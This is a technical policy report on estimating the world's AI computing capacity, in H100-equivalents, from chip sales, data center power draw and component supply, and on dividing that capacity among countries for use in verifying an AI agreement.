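# Estimating AI computing capacity and supercomputer power draw for verification

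## What is being measured, and how does power relate to computing capacity?

Companies and governments train and run AI systems on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centers. The largest of these sites draw as much electricity as a city. Their owners publish little about how many chips they hold, so outside researchers estimate the numbers from sales figures, satellite images, building permits and scattered company statements. Investors and grid planners already have uses for these estimates. An agreement that limited or monitored advanced AI would depend on them much more heavily.

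Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, by comparing what each party declares with evidence that party does not control. If a government gives an inspector a list of its data centers, visiting each one and counting the chips is laborious but possible. However, those visits will not reveal data centers missing from the list. To judge whether the list is complete, the inspector needs a separate figure for how much hardware the country has, to compare with the list's total.

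Lists compiled from outside are also far from complete. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public directory of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the directory covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% probability that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

Electricity is useful for verification because a computing site can't easily do without it and it is fairly hard to hide. Chips fit in a truck, but a large site also needs a substation, backup generators and rows of cooling fans, which are too big for that. Outsiders can therefore often estimate a site's power long before anyone can count its chips, and much of the field relies on estimating the number of chips from the power.

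### FLOP/s, precision and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. The rate means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits speeds up the calculation but makes each number less exact. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed.

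Analysts usually measure AI computing capacity against the H100, a chip that NVIDIA released in 2022. It is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers. To express another chip in H100-equivalents (H100e), analysts divide its 8-bit rating by 1,979 trillion.

This works well for chips that follow the rough rule, but the newest ones don't. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at 17,500 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers but only 4,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers. That makes it 8.8 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits and about 4 times as fast at 16. Ten thousand Rubin chips therefore count as 88,000 H100e at 8 bits or roughly 40,000 at 16. If an agreement counted in H100e without specifying the precision, the parties could dispute the total by a factor of two.

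Manufacturers' speed ratings and product names can cause two smaller errors. Data sheets often list speeds "with sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the rating. Most workloads get no benefit from it, so Epoch AI halves such figures. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, while a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 B200s, so a chip count taken from a press release about GB200s can easily be off by a factor of two.

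The TOP500 list ranks state-run supercomputers at a third precision, 64-bit, using a linear algebra test called Linpack. AI work hardly uses 64-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. Their Linpack scores are similar, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but at 8 bits Eagle is nearly seven times as fast because Fugaku has no chips built for low-precision arithmetic.

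The H100e is a unit for counting hardware, but it is a poor measure of what the hardware can accomplish because, even when carefully defined, it covers only theoretical arithmetic performance. Serving a finished model to users also depends heavily on memory and networking, which improve at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

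### Which chips, and which megawatts

A count of a country's chips can cover those sold, installed, powered or used, and these totals can differ widely. A chip counts as sold when the maker books the revenue, but it may then wait for a building or a grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters before chips go live. This lag matters because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, only about 80% of the capacity ever sold is running if the lag is one quarter, and 63% if it is two. A gap of that size between sales records and a list of sites could mean that chips are being concealed, or that they are still waiting to go live.

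Installed chips are not always switched on, and even when they are, they do not reach their rated speed. The share of that speed they reach is called utilisation. Pilz and colleagues assume it is 40% for large training runs.

Megawatts measure the rate at which a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours measure the total energy it uses over time. A site that drew 100 MW continuously for a year would use 876,000 MWh. Real sites use less because of idle time and maintenance, and Epoch AI estimates that their average consumption is 60–80% of capacity. Dividing a site's annual electricity use by the 8,760 hours in a year would therefore underestimate its capacity by 20–40%.

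A figure in megawatts can refer to contracted power, rated power or actual draw. Contracted power is the most that a utility has agreed to supply, and it usually includes room for failures and expansion. Rated power is what the manufacturer tells builders to plan for. Actual draw is what a meter would show. NVIDIA warns that the rating is "not a prediction of observed workload power". Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The server was rated at 10.2 kW, but its highest measured draw was about 8.4 kW, with the chips close to fully busy.

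Real training runs spread over thousands of servers, so measurements from one server are weak evidence. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds public readings from a cloud company's training runs, some across many servers. Even heavy workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rated power, and estimates that used the rating were off from the true consumption by 27–37%.

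How this error affects an inspector's estimate depends on the starting measurement. Dividing a meter reading by rated power gives too few chips. If servers run at 76% of their rated power, the site holds about a third more of them than this calculation suggests. Rated power is more reliable for estimates based on the size of the substation or cooling plant, because builders have traditionally sized that equipment for peak load.

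The last distinction is between IT power, which servers, storage and network equipment draw, and facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is always above 1. Epoch AI gives 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power for the 96 sites in its directory, a PUE of 1.3.

People quote both IT power and total facility power, often without saying which. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that this was IT power. If it was facility power, IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

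PUE can be given as an average or a peak, and the peak is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similarly large companies, and 1.4 elsewhere.

### From megawatts to chips

The conversion takes three steps:

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

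H100e = number of chips × speed relative to an H100

A site full of H100s, with 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4, has 71.4 MW of IT power (100 MW ÷ 1.4). Each H100 is rated at 700 W. Including its share of the server's other processors, memory and fans raises this to 1,275 W, and its share of the switches and storage outside the server adds another 14%, for a total of 1,454 W. The site therefore holds about 49,000 chips, or 49,000 H100e. With a PUE of 1.2, it would hold 57,000.

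The table repeats the calculation for two later NVIDIA systems. The power per Rubin chip is based on NVIDIA's maximum rating of 227 kW for a 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. Epoch AI assumes 14% for outside equipment, a figure it took from the GB200 design and applies to all chips.

| 100 MW of facility power, PUE 1.4 | H100 | B200 (GB200 rack) | Rubin (Vera Rubin rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71.4 MW | 71.4 MW | 71.4 MW |
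| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,833 W | 3,153 W |
| IT power per chip | 1,454 W | 2,090 W | 3,594 W |
| Number of chips | 49,000 | 34,000 | 20,000 |
| Speed relative to an H100 (8-bit) | 1 | 2.53 | 8.84 |
| H100e | 49,000 | 86,000 | 176,000 |

Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 site draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, by multiplying overhead factors of 1.53 within the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the facility. The chips therefore get about 41% of the electricity.

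Estimating what a developer could do with a given capacity requires knowing utilisation and time. The 49,000 H100s have a combined 8-bit rating of 9.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of training.

Pilz and colleagues used the formula in reverse, to estimate power from chip counts, for most of the systems in their dataset. For Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip machine and the leading system in March 2025, it gives about 310 MW. Where owners had reported a power figure, the estimates correlated with those figures at 0.97. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a high correlation is easy to get when systems differ so much in size, and it would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too low. The overhead multiplier is a likely source of such a bias. The paper multiplies chip power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the hardware, while Epoch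 AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its dataset of GPU clusters, uses 1.82, though both cite the same NVIDIA server. The choice of multiplier alone changes the estimate by more than a tenth.

The Rubin column has a bigger problem, because NVIDIA advertises 40,000 Rubin chips in 100 MW, twice the table's 20,000. Three assumptions, whose effects multiply, seem to account for the gap. NVIDIA uses a PUE of 1.1 where the table uses 1.4, which raises the chip count by a factor of 1.27. It also appears to leave out the 14% for outside equipment. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from MaxLPS, a power-management system that monitors each rack's draw and shifts unused power allowance to other racks, so an operator can install chips whose combined ratings exceed what the site can supply.

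NVIDIA's number is a projection for inference (running finished models), and the company says that training leaves less headroom. Still, its engineers report that in an inference test they cut the power set aside for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without losing throughput. The rack's maximum rating is 227 kW. If operators adopt such software widely, dividing a site's power capacity by rated power will undercount its chips, even when the inspector knows that capacity exactly.

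### How the errors combine

Since the conversion only multiplies and divides, its errors are easiest to handle as factors. Write the whole thing as

C = P × f × r ÷ (PUE × w)

where C is capacity in H100e, P is facility power, f is occupancy (the share of the available IT power that installed chips would fill), r is relative speed and w is IT power per chip. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and for independent errors in a sum the variances add. The recipe is to express each uncertainty as a factor either way, take its logarithm, square it, add up the squares, take the root and convert back.

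Suppose the inspector knows that a site has 100 MW of facility power and that its chips are either H100s or GB200-generation chips. The ranges below for PUE and other IT equipment come from Epoch AI's model, and the occupancy range is an assumption for this example.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | Factor either way | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.7 | 1.24 | 22% |
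| Other IT equipment, relative to servers | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.16 | 10% |
| Occupancy | 60% to 100% | 1.29 | 30% |
| Chip type | H100 or GB200 | 1.33 | 37% |
| All together | | 1.59 | |

The site holds about 51,000 H100e, with an interval of 32,000 to 81,000 if each range is read as a 90% interval. Multiplying the four factors together would give an uncertainty factor of 2.5 instead of 1.6, but a miss that large would require all four errors to be near their worst and in the same direction.

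Chip type is the largest source of error even when the site could hold only two adjacent generations. If the site might also hold Rubin chips, the combined error factor rises to 2.1, and chip type accounts for three quarters of the variance. If the inspector knows the chip, the factor falls to 1.44. So for a site whose power is already known, identifying the chips reduces the error more than measuring the PUE more precisely. The error is larger when outsiders must also estimate the power. Epoch AI believes its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and using that uncertainty in place of the PUE term brings the combined factor to about 1.8 for the two-generation case.

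Real sites show the same pattern. The largest known AI data center by IT power is the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, or 789 H100e per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,112,000 H100e, or 1,175 per megawatt. The difference arises because Amazon's own Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's recent ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* implies only about 480 H100e per megawatt at a Chinese site running Huawei chips. Computing figures are unsettled even where the power is well studied. Epoch AI's November dashboard lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, 35% above the number in its directory.

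The recipe makes two simplifications that matter. First, it treats the errors as independent, which they probably aren't quite. The newest chips tend to come with liquid cooling and a low PUE, so a site with better chips than expected is likely to have more of them than expected too. The second simplification affects totals. Across a hundred similar sites, errors that vary from site to site mostly cancel, which would shrink a 1.6-fold uncertainty to around 5%, but an error in a shared assumption doesn't cancel. If 1.14 is the wrong allowance for outside equipment, the national total is off by the same proportion as each site's estimate.

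### Why the ratio goes out of date

In the conversion table, 100 MW powers 3.6 times as much computing capacity with Rubin chips as with H100s. The H100 dates from 2022 and Rubin is in full production in 2026, so computing capacity per megawatt has grown by about 37% a year.

Longer series give similar rates. Pilz and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43, and that nearly all of the improvement came from better chips. PUE was already close to 1 in their estimates, so it could improve little further. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time at two years. The group's more recent overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would imply 29% a year. For planned systems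 whose chips do not exist yet, Epoch AI assumes 26% a year.

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound quickly. A megawatt of new chips would provide 3.2 times as much computing capacity after five years at 26% a year, 4.3 times at 34% and 5.4 times at 40%. A limit in megawatts, which some might favor because power is easier to see, would therefore allow more computing capacity each year without amendment. An inspector who kept using the H100 ratio of 688 H100e per megawatt of IT power would estimate a Rubin site at little more than a quarter of its real capacity.

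The ratio for a whole country changes more slowly than the ratio for new chips, because old chips stay in service for years. It also changes unevenly, since an owner can replace the H100s in an existing building with Rubin racks. This could more than triple the site's computing capacity with no change in its contracted power and possibly little change visible by satellite, apart from any new cooling the racks require.

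## How much AI computing capacity exists in the world?

The best public estimate of the world's AI computing capacity comes from financial accounts, because no one counts the chips directly. Six companies probably design the chips that provide more than 90% of this capacity, and most of them, or their suppliers, report their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database launched in January 2026, converts revenue and other disclosures into chip counts for each quarter since 2022. By its figures, chip makers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Sales since then have probably doubled that total.

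### From NVIDIA's revenue to a chip count

NVIDIA sells about two thirds of the capacity, and its accounts are the most informative. Each quarter it reports "compute" revenue separately from networking revenue. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. To estimate how many chips were sold, Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by its average price.

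NVIDIA reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200, for the quarter that ended on January 26, 2025. Removing 3% for software and cloud leaves $10.7 billion. Epoch AI's price range for a B200 in a GB200 system is $33,000 to $42,000, with a geometric mean of about $37,200. Dividing the revenue by the mean price gives 287,000 chips, and the price range gives 254,000 to 323,000. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so NVIDIA sold about 725,000 H100e of Blackwell chips that quarter.

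Epoch AI then converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by spreading each fiscal quarter's chips evenly over its days. About 70% of this fiscal quarter fell before the end of December, which would put 205,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's own table lists 201,000.

Price is the hard part to estimate because NVIDIA publishes no price list and press reports mix prices for bare chips with prices for whole servers. One estimate put the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above that of its chips. Most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so NVIDIA receives only a little of that premium. For the H100 and H200, from the earlier Hopper generation, Epoch AI uses prices of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

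To turn these ranges into a 90% interval, a program randomly draws a value for each uncertain input, does the division, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 90% of the results. For the 201,000 chips above, the interval runs from 172,000 to 235,000, a factor of 1.17 either way. The price range alone would give a factor of 1.13, so most of the uncertainty comes from price and the rest mainly from how Epoch AI splits the revenue. Most chips in the database have wider intervals, a factor of about 1.5 either way.

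### The check against NVIDIA's disclosure

In late 2025, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the usual count for Blackwell is 3 million.

| Shipped outside China through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | NVIDIA's disclosure | Difference |
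|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, counted in chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, counted in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the chip count but not in the H100e total, because each missing Blackwell chip lowers that total 2.5 times as much as each extra Hopper chip raises it.

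The Hopper result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the agreement comes from fitting the model to Huang's disclosure. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had applied higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had started.

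Blackwell is the better test, and it suggests that Epoch AI's published intervals for NVIDIA are too narrow, at least for a new product. The upper ends of all the quarterly Blackwell intervals add up to 2.97 million chips, still just short of 3 million. A proper interval for the sum would be narrower than one made by adding the ends, unless every quarter's error went in the same direction.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper, at about $126 billion compared with the $100 billion Huang stated. If Huang is right, the extra $26 billion would more than cover the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips, which would cost about $18 billion at $40,000 each. However, NVIDIA's remarks to investors about the revenue split were fairly specific, which counts against this explanation. Blackwell chips may instead have sold for less than Epoch AI assumes, because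 it applies the prices of GB200 and GB300 systems to all of them and standalone chips are cheaper. An average price 15% lower would close the gap without reassigning any revenue from Hopper.

Two other possible explanations account for less of the difference. The model leaves out the L40, a cheaper data center chip, and so counts its revenue as Hopper revenue, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion in L40 revenue for 2023. Rounding doesn't explain the difference either, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, and Huang said 6 million. Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved.

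### The other designers

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, shows how much computing capacity each of the largest chip designers added in the last quarter of 2025. The last column gives the evidence behind Epoch AI's counts.

| Designer | H100e added, Q4 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% | Its own compute revenue |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom |
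| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | Revenue it only partly discloses |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | A chip count it disclosed in February 2026 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | Outside analysts' counts |

Google does not disclose how many of its AI chips, called TPUs, it has, but Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, reports its AI chip revenue. That revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. To estimate the price of a chip, Epoch adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin, probably around 60%. A TPU v7 that costs about $5,000 to make would cost Google around $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

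The bigger uncertainty is which TPUs the money bought. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older v5e (74,000 H100e) or 244,000 of the v6e (226,000 H100e). Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix rely heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. When it revised those assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of Google's computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

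Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimate for Amazon, and its first attempt was far too high. In January 2026, it put total shipments of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million and was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. It based this estimate on two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which it thought held about a million of the chips, but it had to guess what share of all Trainium2s they represented. In February, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". If the campus estimates were right, those two sites held nearly three quarters of the chips, compared with the 40% or so implied by the January estimate. An inspector who extrapolates from known sites to a national total would face the same risk, even after counting every known site correctly.

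Amazon's disclosure makes the estimate of its Trainium2 chips much more certain, to within perhaps 10%. The remaining uncertainty arises because "landed" in the disclosure could mean delivered or running. The number of older Amazon chips is still very uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million. Epoch AI's published method leaves out the new Trainium3.

AMD said its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue together with that of ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct chips made up 25–40% of AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 40–53% in the third. It then estimates the number of chips sold by dividing Instinct revenue by analysts' price estimates, which for some models differ by a factor of two.

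The estimate for Huawei now has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI has no revenue figures to start from, so it combines outside counts, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025, and it warns readers not to take its intervals "too literally". This uncertainty hardly affects the world total, but it matters a great deal for China's.

For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, the number of chips sold is more certain than their speed. Its annual report lists 117,436 units sold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from revenue that about 7,000 of these were small embedded chips, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.26 H100e each, they add up to about 29,000 H100e, or 0.2% of that year's world sales.

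The estimate of the world total is more stable than the estimates for individual chip designers. The upward revision for Google added about 0.8 million H100e and the downward revision for Amazon removed about 0.7 million, so the total barely changed. Those revisions offset each other by luck, but NVIDIA accounts for two thirds of the total, so even a large error for a smaller designer changes it by only a few percent. Errors in an estimate for one company or country are not diluted in this way.

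### The total so far

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January 2026. The chips needed more than 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

That figure appears to cover only the chips. Multiplying the chip counts in Epoch AI's January table by each chip model's rated power gives about 12 GW. A data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so running all of these chips would have taken more than 20 GW.

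By mid-2026, Epoch AI had complete data for the last quarter of 2025 and estimated that the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of that year, more than half of it sold during the year. *AI chips*, an index of Epoch AI's work, dates the latest update of the sales data to November 24, 2026, and gives the latest growth rates, which can be used to extend the estimate. The world added 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the next three quarters added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million, for a total of about 42 million at the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's other recent figure, 2.6-fold growth in total capacity over a year, gives about 40 million, or roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits.

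Google's shipments fit this trend. They reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 1.9 million expected from 2.5-fold annual growth since the end of 2025. NVIDIA is harder to judge because, as of July, it had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips, and buyers may have been waiting for them.

Estimating the total from a list of sites can give a very different answer. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites held about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed capacity. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e, well above the roughly 33 million that companies would have sold by then on the trend above, probably because the list includes sites still under construction.

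### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that seem to conflict. In January 2026, it reported that world computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months (90% interval of six to eight months). By November, it reported that quarterly additions to that capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The two rates differ mostly because they cover different years. Only the first includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI fitted both trends to quarterly sales, although it described the first as growth in total capacity.

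However, the total can also grow faster than additions for a while, as the table shows. The table uses Epoch AI's January data through 2024 and its later figures for 2025.

| | Added in Q4 (million H100e) | Growth in a year | Total at year-end (million H100e) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.09 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 1.9 | 3.6× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
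| 2025 | 4.5 | 2.4× | 20 | 2.9× |

In 2025 total capacity doubled about every eight months, while additions doubled about every nine and a half. The total grew faster because recent chips still made up an unusually large share of it when sales growth slowed after 2023. If additions grow by a constant factor q each quarter, the latest quarter's share of the total eventually settles at 1 − 1/q, and the total also grows by q each quarter. That share is 36% with sixfold annual growth and 20% with 2.5-fold annual growth. By the end of 2025 the latest quarter's share had fallen to about 22%, and the total's 2.6-fold growth since then suggests that the two growth rates are now almost equal.

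The seven-month rate is therefore out of date. Applying it to the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives 66 million a year later, while 2.6-fold annual growth gives 52 million.

The growth estimate was probably already somewhat too high. The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, so all their chips that year count as growth. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. In its January table, however, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. More than half of that share was Amazon's, and Epoch AI has since lowered its Amazon figure.

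### Checking the count against components

An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does the packaging and makes most of the advanced wafers, and three companies make nearly all of the memory. The chip counts would be wrong if they required more of these components than the world produced.

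Epoch AI ran this comparison for NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. It first moves each chip back 8 to 10 weeks, from its sale to the time when the factory used the components. Then it works out how much of each component the chips needed, allowing for those that fail in production. For packaging, the formula is

wafers needed = number of chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

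Epoch AI uses other evidence to estimate supply. It estimates the number of wafers TSMC sold by dividing the company's wafer revenue by a price of about $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer. For packaging, it uses industry reports that capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For memory, it uses manufacturers' figures of about $35 billion for the 2025 market.

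By this estimate, the four designers used about 10% of the advanced wafers, 87% of the packaging capacity and 90% of the memory in 2025. Wafer supply is almost useless as a check on Epoch AI's chip count, because the designers could have made several times as many chips without running out of wafers. But if their output had been much more than 11–15% above Epoch AI's estimate, with the same mix of models, they would have needed more packaging and memory than the world supplied. The supply estimates are also uncertain, so this limit could be several percent higher or lower.

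The memory supply ceiling can't show whether Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwell chips or the model's 2.54 million is right, because both fit within it. The 460,000 additional chips in Huang's figure would have needed $1.3–2.0 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI estimates that about $3.5 billion of 2025's supply was left over after accounting for the four designers.

The check is only partly independent, since its chip counts come from the same sales data. It also can't reveal counts that are too high, because they would only add to the leftover supply, which could equally be idle capacity or another company's purchases. Epoch AI's packaging figures agree closely with those of outside analysts. For NVIDIA in 2024, for example, Epoch AI's figure is 187,000 wafers and the bank JP Morgan's is 192,000. But such analysts often don't publish their methods and may well rely on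 the same industry reports.

The leftover supply may be the most useful part for verification. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it at the time, ahead of US export controls, and the leftover share fell to 15% in the next quarter. A very large buyer outside the known companies therefore shows up in the component accounts, but a buyer taking a few percent probably would not, because the quarterly figures depend too much on assumptions about timing and inventory.

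### What the total leaves out

The sales data exclude chips that a company has made but not sold. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses in its component model, NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Including them would add 3.5% to the world total. An agreement that covered all existing chips would have to count them.

Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers, whose chips it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. The 10% figure is a judgment based on fairly shallow research into each company, so it is less certain than the figures for the large designers. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips but publish little about their sales. Epoch AI excludes gaming processors too, though some can do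 small-scale AI work.

Retired and failed chips cause an error in the other direction, because Epoch AI subtracts nothing for chips no longer in use. It thinks that AI chips typically last three to six years. The effect is small so far, since the total at the end of 2025 would have been only 8% lower if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024. Early failures could have a similar effect. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the average unit of capacity is only about 1.1 years old, so if 5% of chips failed each year (a rate assumed here for illustration), about 5% of the recorded total would be gone.

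If an agreement stopped or slowed chip production, the average chip would get older every year. Within three to six years of a complete halt, most of the recorded chips could be out of service. An inspector using cumulative sales would be looking for hardware that no longer existed, and a government could explain missing chips by saying they had worn out, so records of retired and destroyed chips would become as important as sales records.

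For now, the largest gap is between delivery and operation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that chips take one quarter to install. A lag of half a quarter to two quarters, Epoch's full range, would mean that between 26 and 37 million of the roughly 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 were in operation. With a two-quarter lag, the chips not yet running would have more than twice the computing capacity that the world had bought by the end of 2024.

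## How is AI computing capacity divided among countries?

An estimator can divide the world's roughly 42 million H100e among countries by where the chips are, which country's companies own them, or which country's developers use them. For most chips in the United States, all three methods give the same answer, but for chips elsewhere they often give different answers.

Megaspeed, for example, is a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing capacity) that Epoch AI describes as a Singaporean company with data centers in Malaysia. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026), the Megaspeed case drew attention to Chinese companies working remotely on chips outside China. A Megaspeed cluster rented by a Chinese developer is Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Even the ownership is uncertain, because C4ADS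 (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy roughly 100,000 to 130,000 H100s with their servers at 2024 prices. Counting capacity by location instead of ownership can therefore move a lot of it from one country to another. If countries in an agreement used different rules, they could also count the same cluster twice or miss it entirely. For example, both Malaysia and Singapore would declare the cluster if Malaysia counted by location and Singapore by ownership, but neither would if they swapped rules.

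Each rule also goes with a different kind of access: the host country can let inspectors into the building, while the owner's country can ask for purchase records. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find that ownership and location also differ across the AI supply chain as a whole. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain but Switzerland hosts only one, while Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. They caution that neither ownership nor location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

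Use is the hardest of the three to define. Bresnick points out that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When Amazon runs that model, anyone counting capacity by use would have to assign it either to China, because DeepSeek developed the model, or to the United States, because Amazon operates the chips.

### Listing clusters one by one

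The most direct way to estimate national shares is to find as many clusters as possible and add up their capacity by country. Pilz and colleagues did this for AI supercomputers, which they define as systems on a single campus that, when they started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They searched company announcements, the TOP500 list, records of notable AI models and the results of automated Google searches, and found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and 225 from before 2019. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the listed systems' total 16-bit performance and China about 15%.

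The authors think the list covers 10–20% of all the capacity that fits their definition. They compared it with three other sources:

- **Chip production.** The list contains about 10% of the relevant chips made in 2023 and 2024.
- **Company holdings.** It contains about 15% of the chips that the largest companies held at the start of 2025.
- **Training runs.** It contains about half of the systems that developers used for the 25 largest known training runs.

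The comparison with production is uncertain because production estimates vary. Public sources cited elsewhere in the paper imply anything from 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s for those two years. Epoch AI's later sales data allow another check. The American, Chinese and EU systems on the list total about 1.01 million H100e, or 15% of the 6.9 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2024.

The much higher figure for training runs suggests that the list includes a far larger share of famous clusters than of ordinary ones. Coverage also varies by owner. The list includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably includes a larger share of government machines than of private ones.

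Low coverage distorts national shares only when it varies between countries, and that variation can also create false trends. On the list, China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the rise was real.

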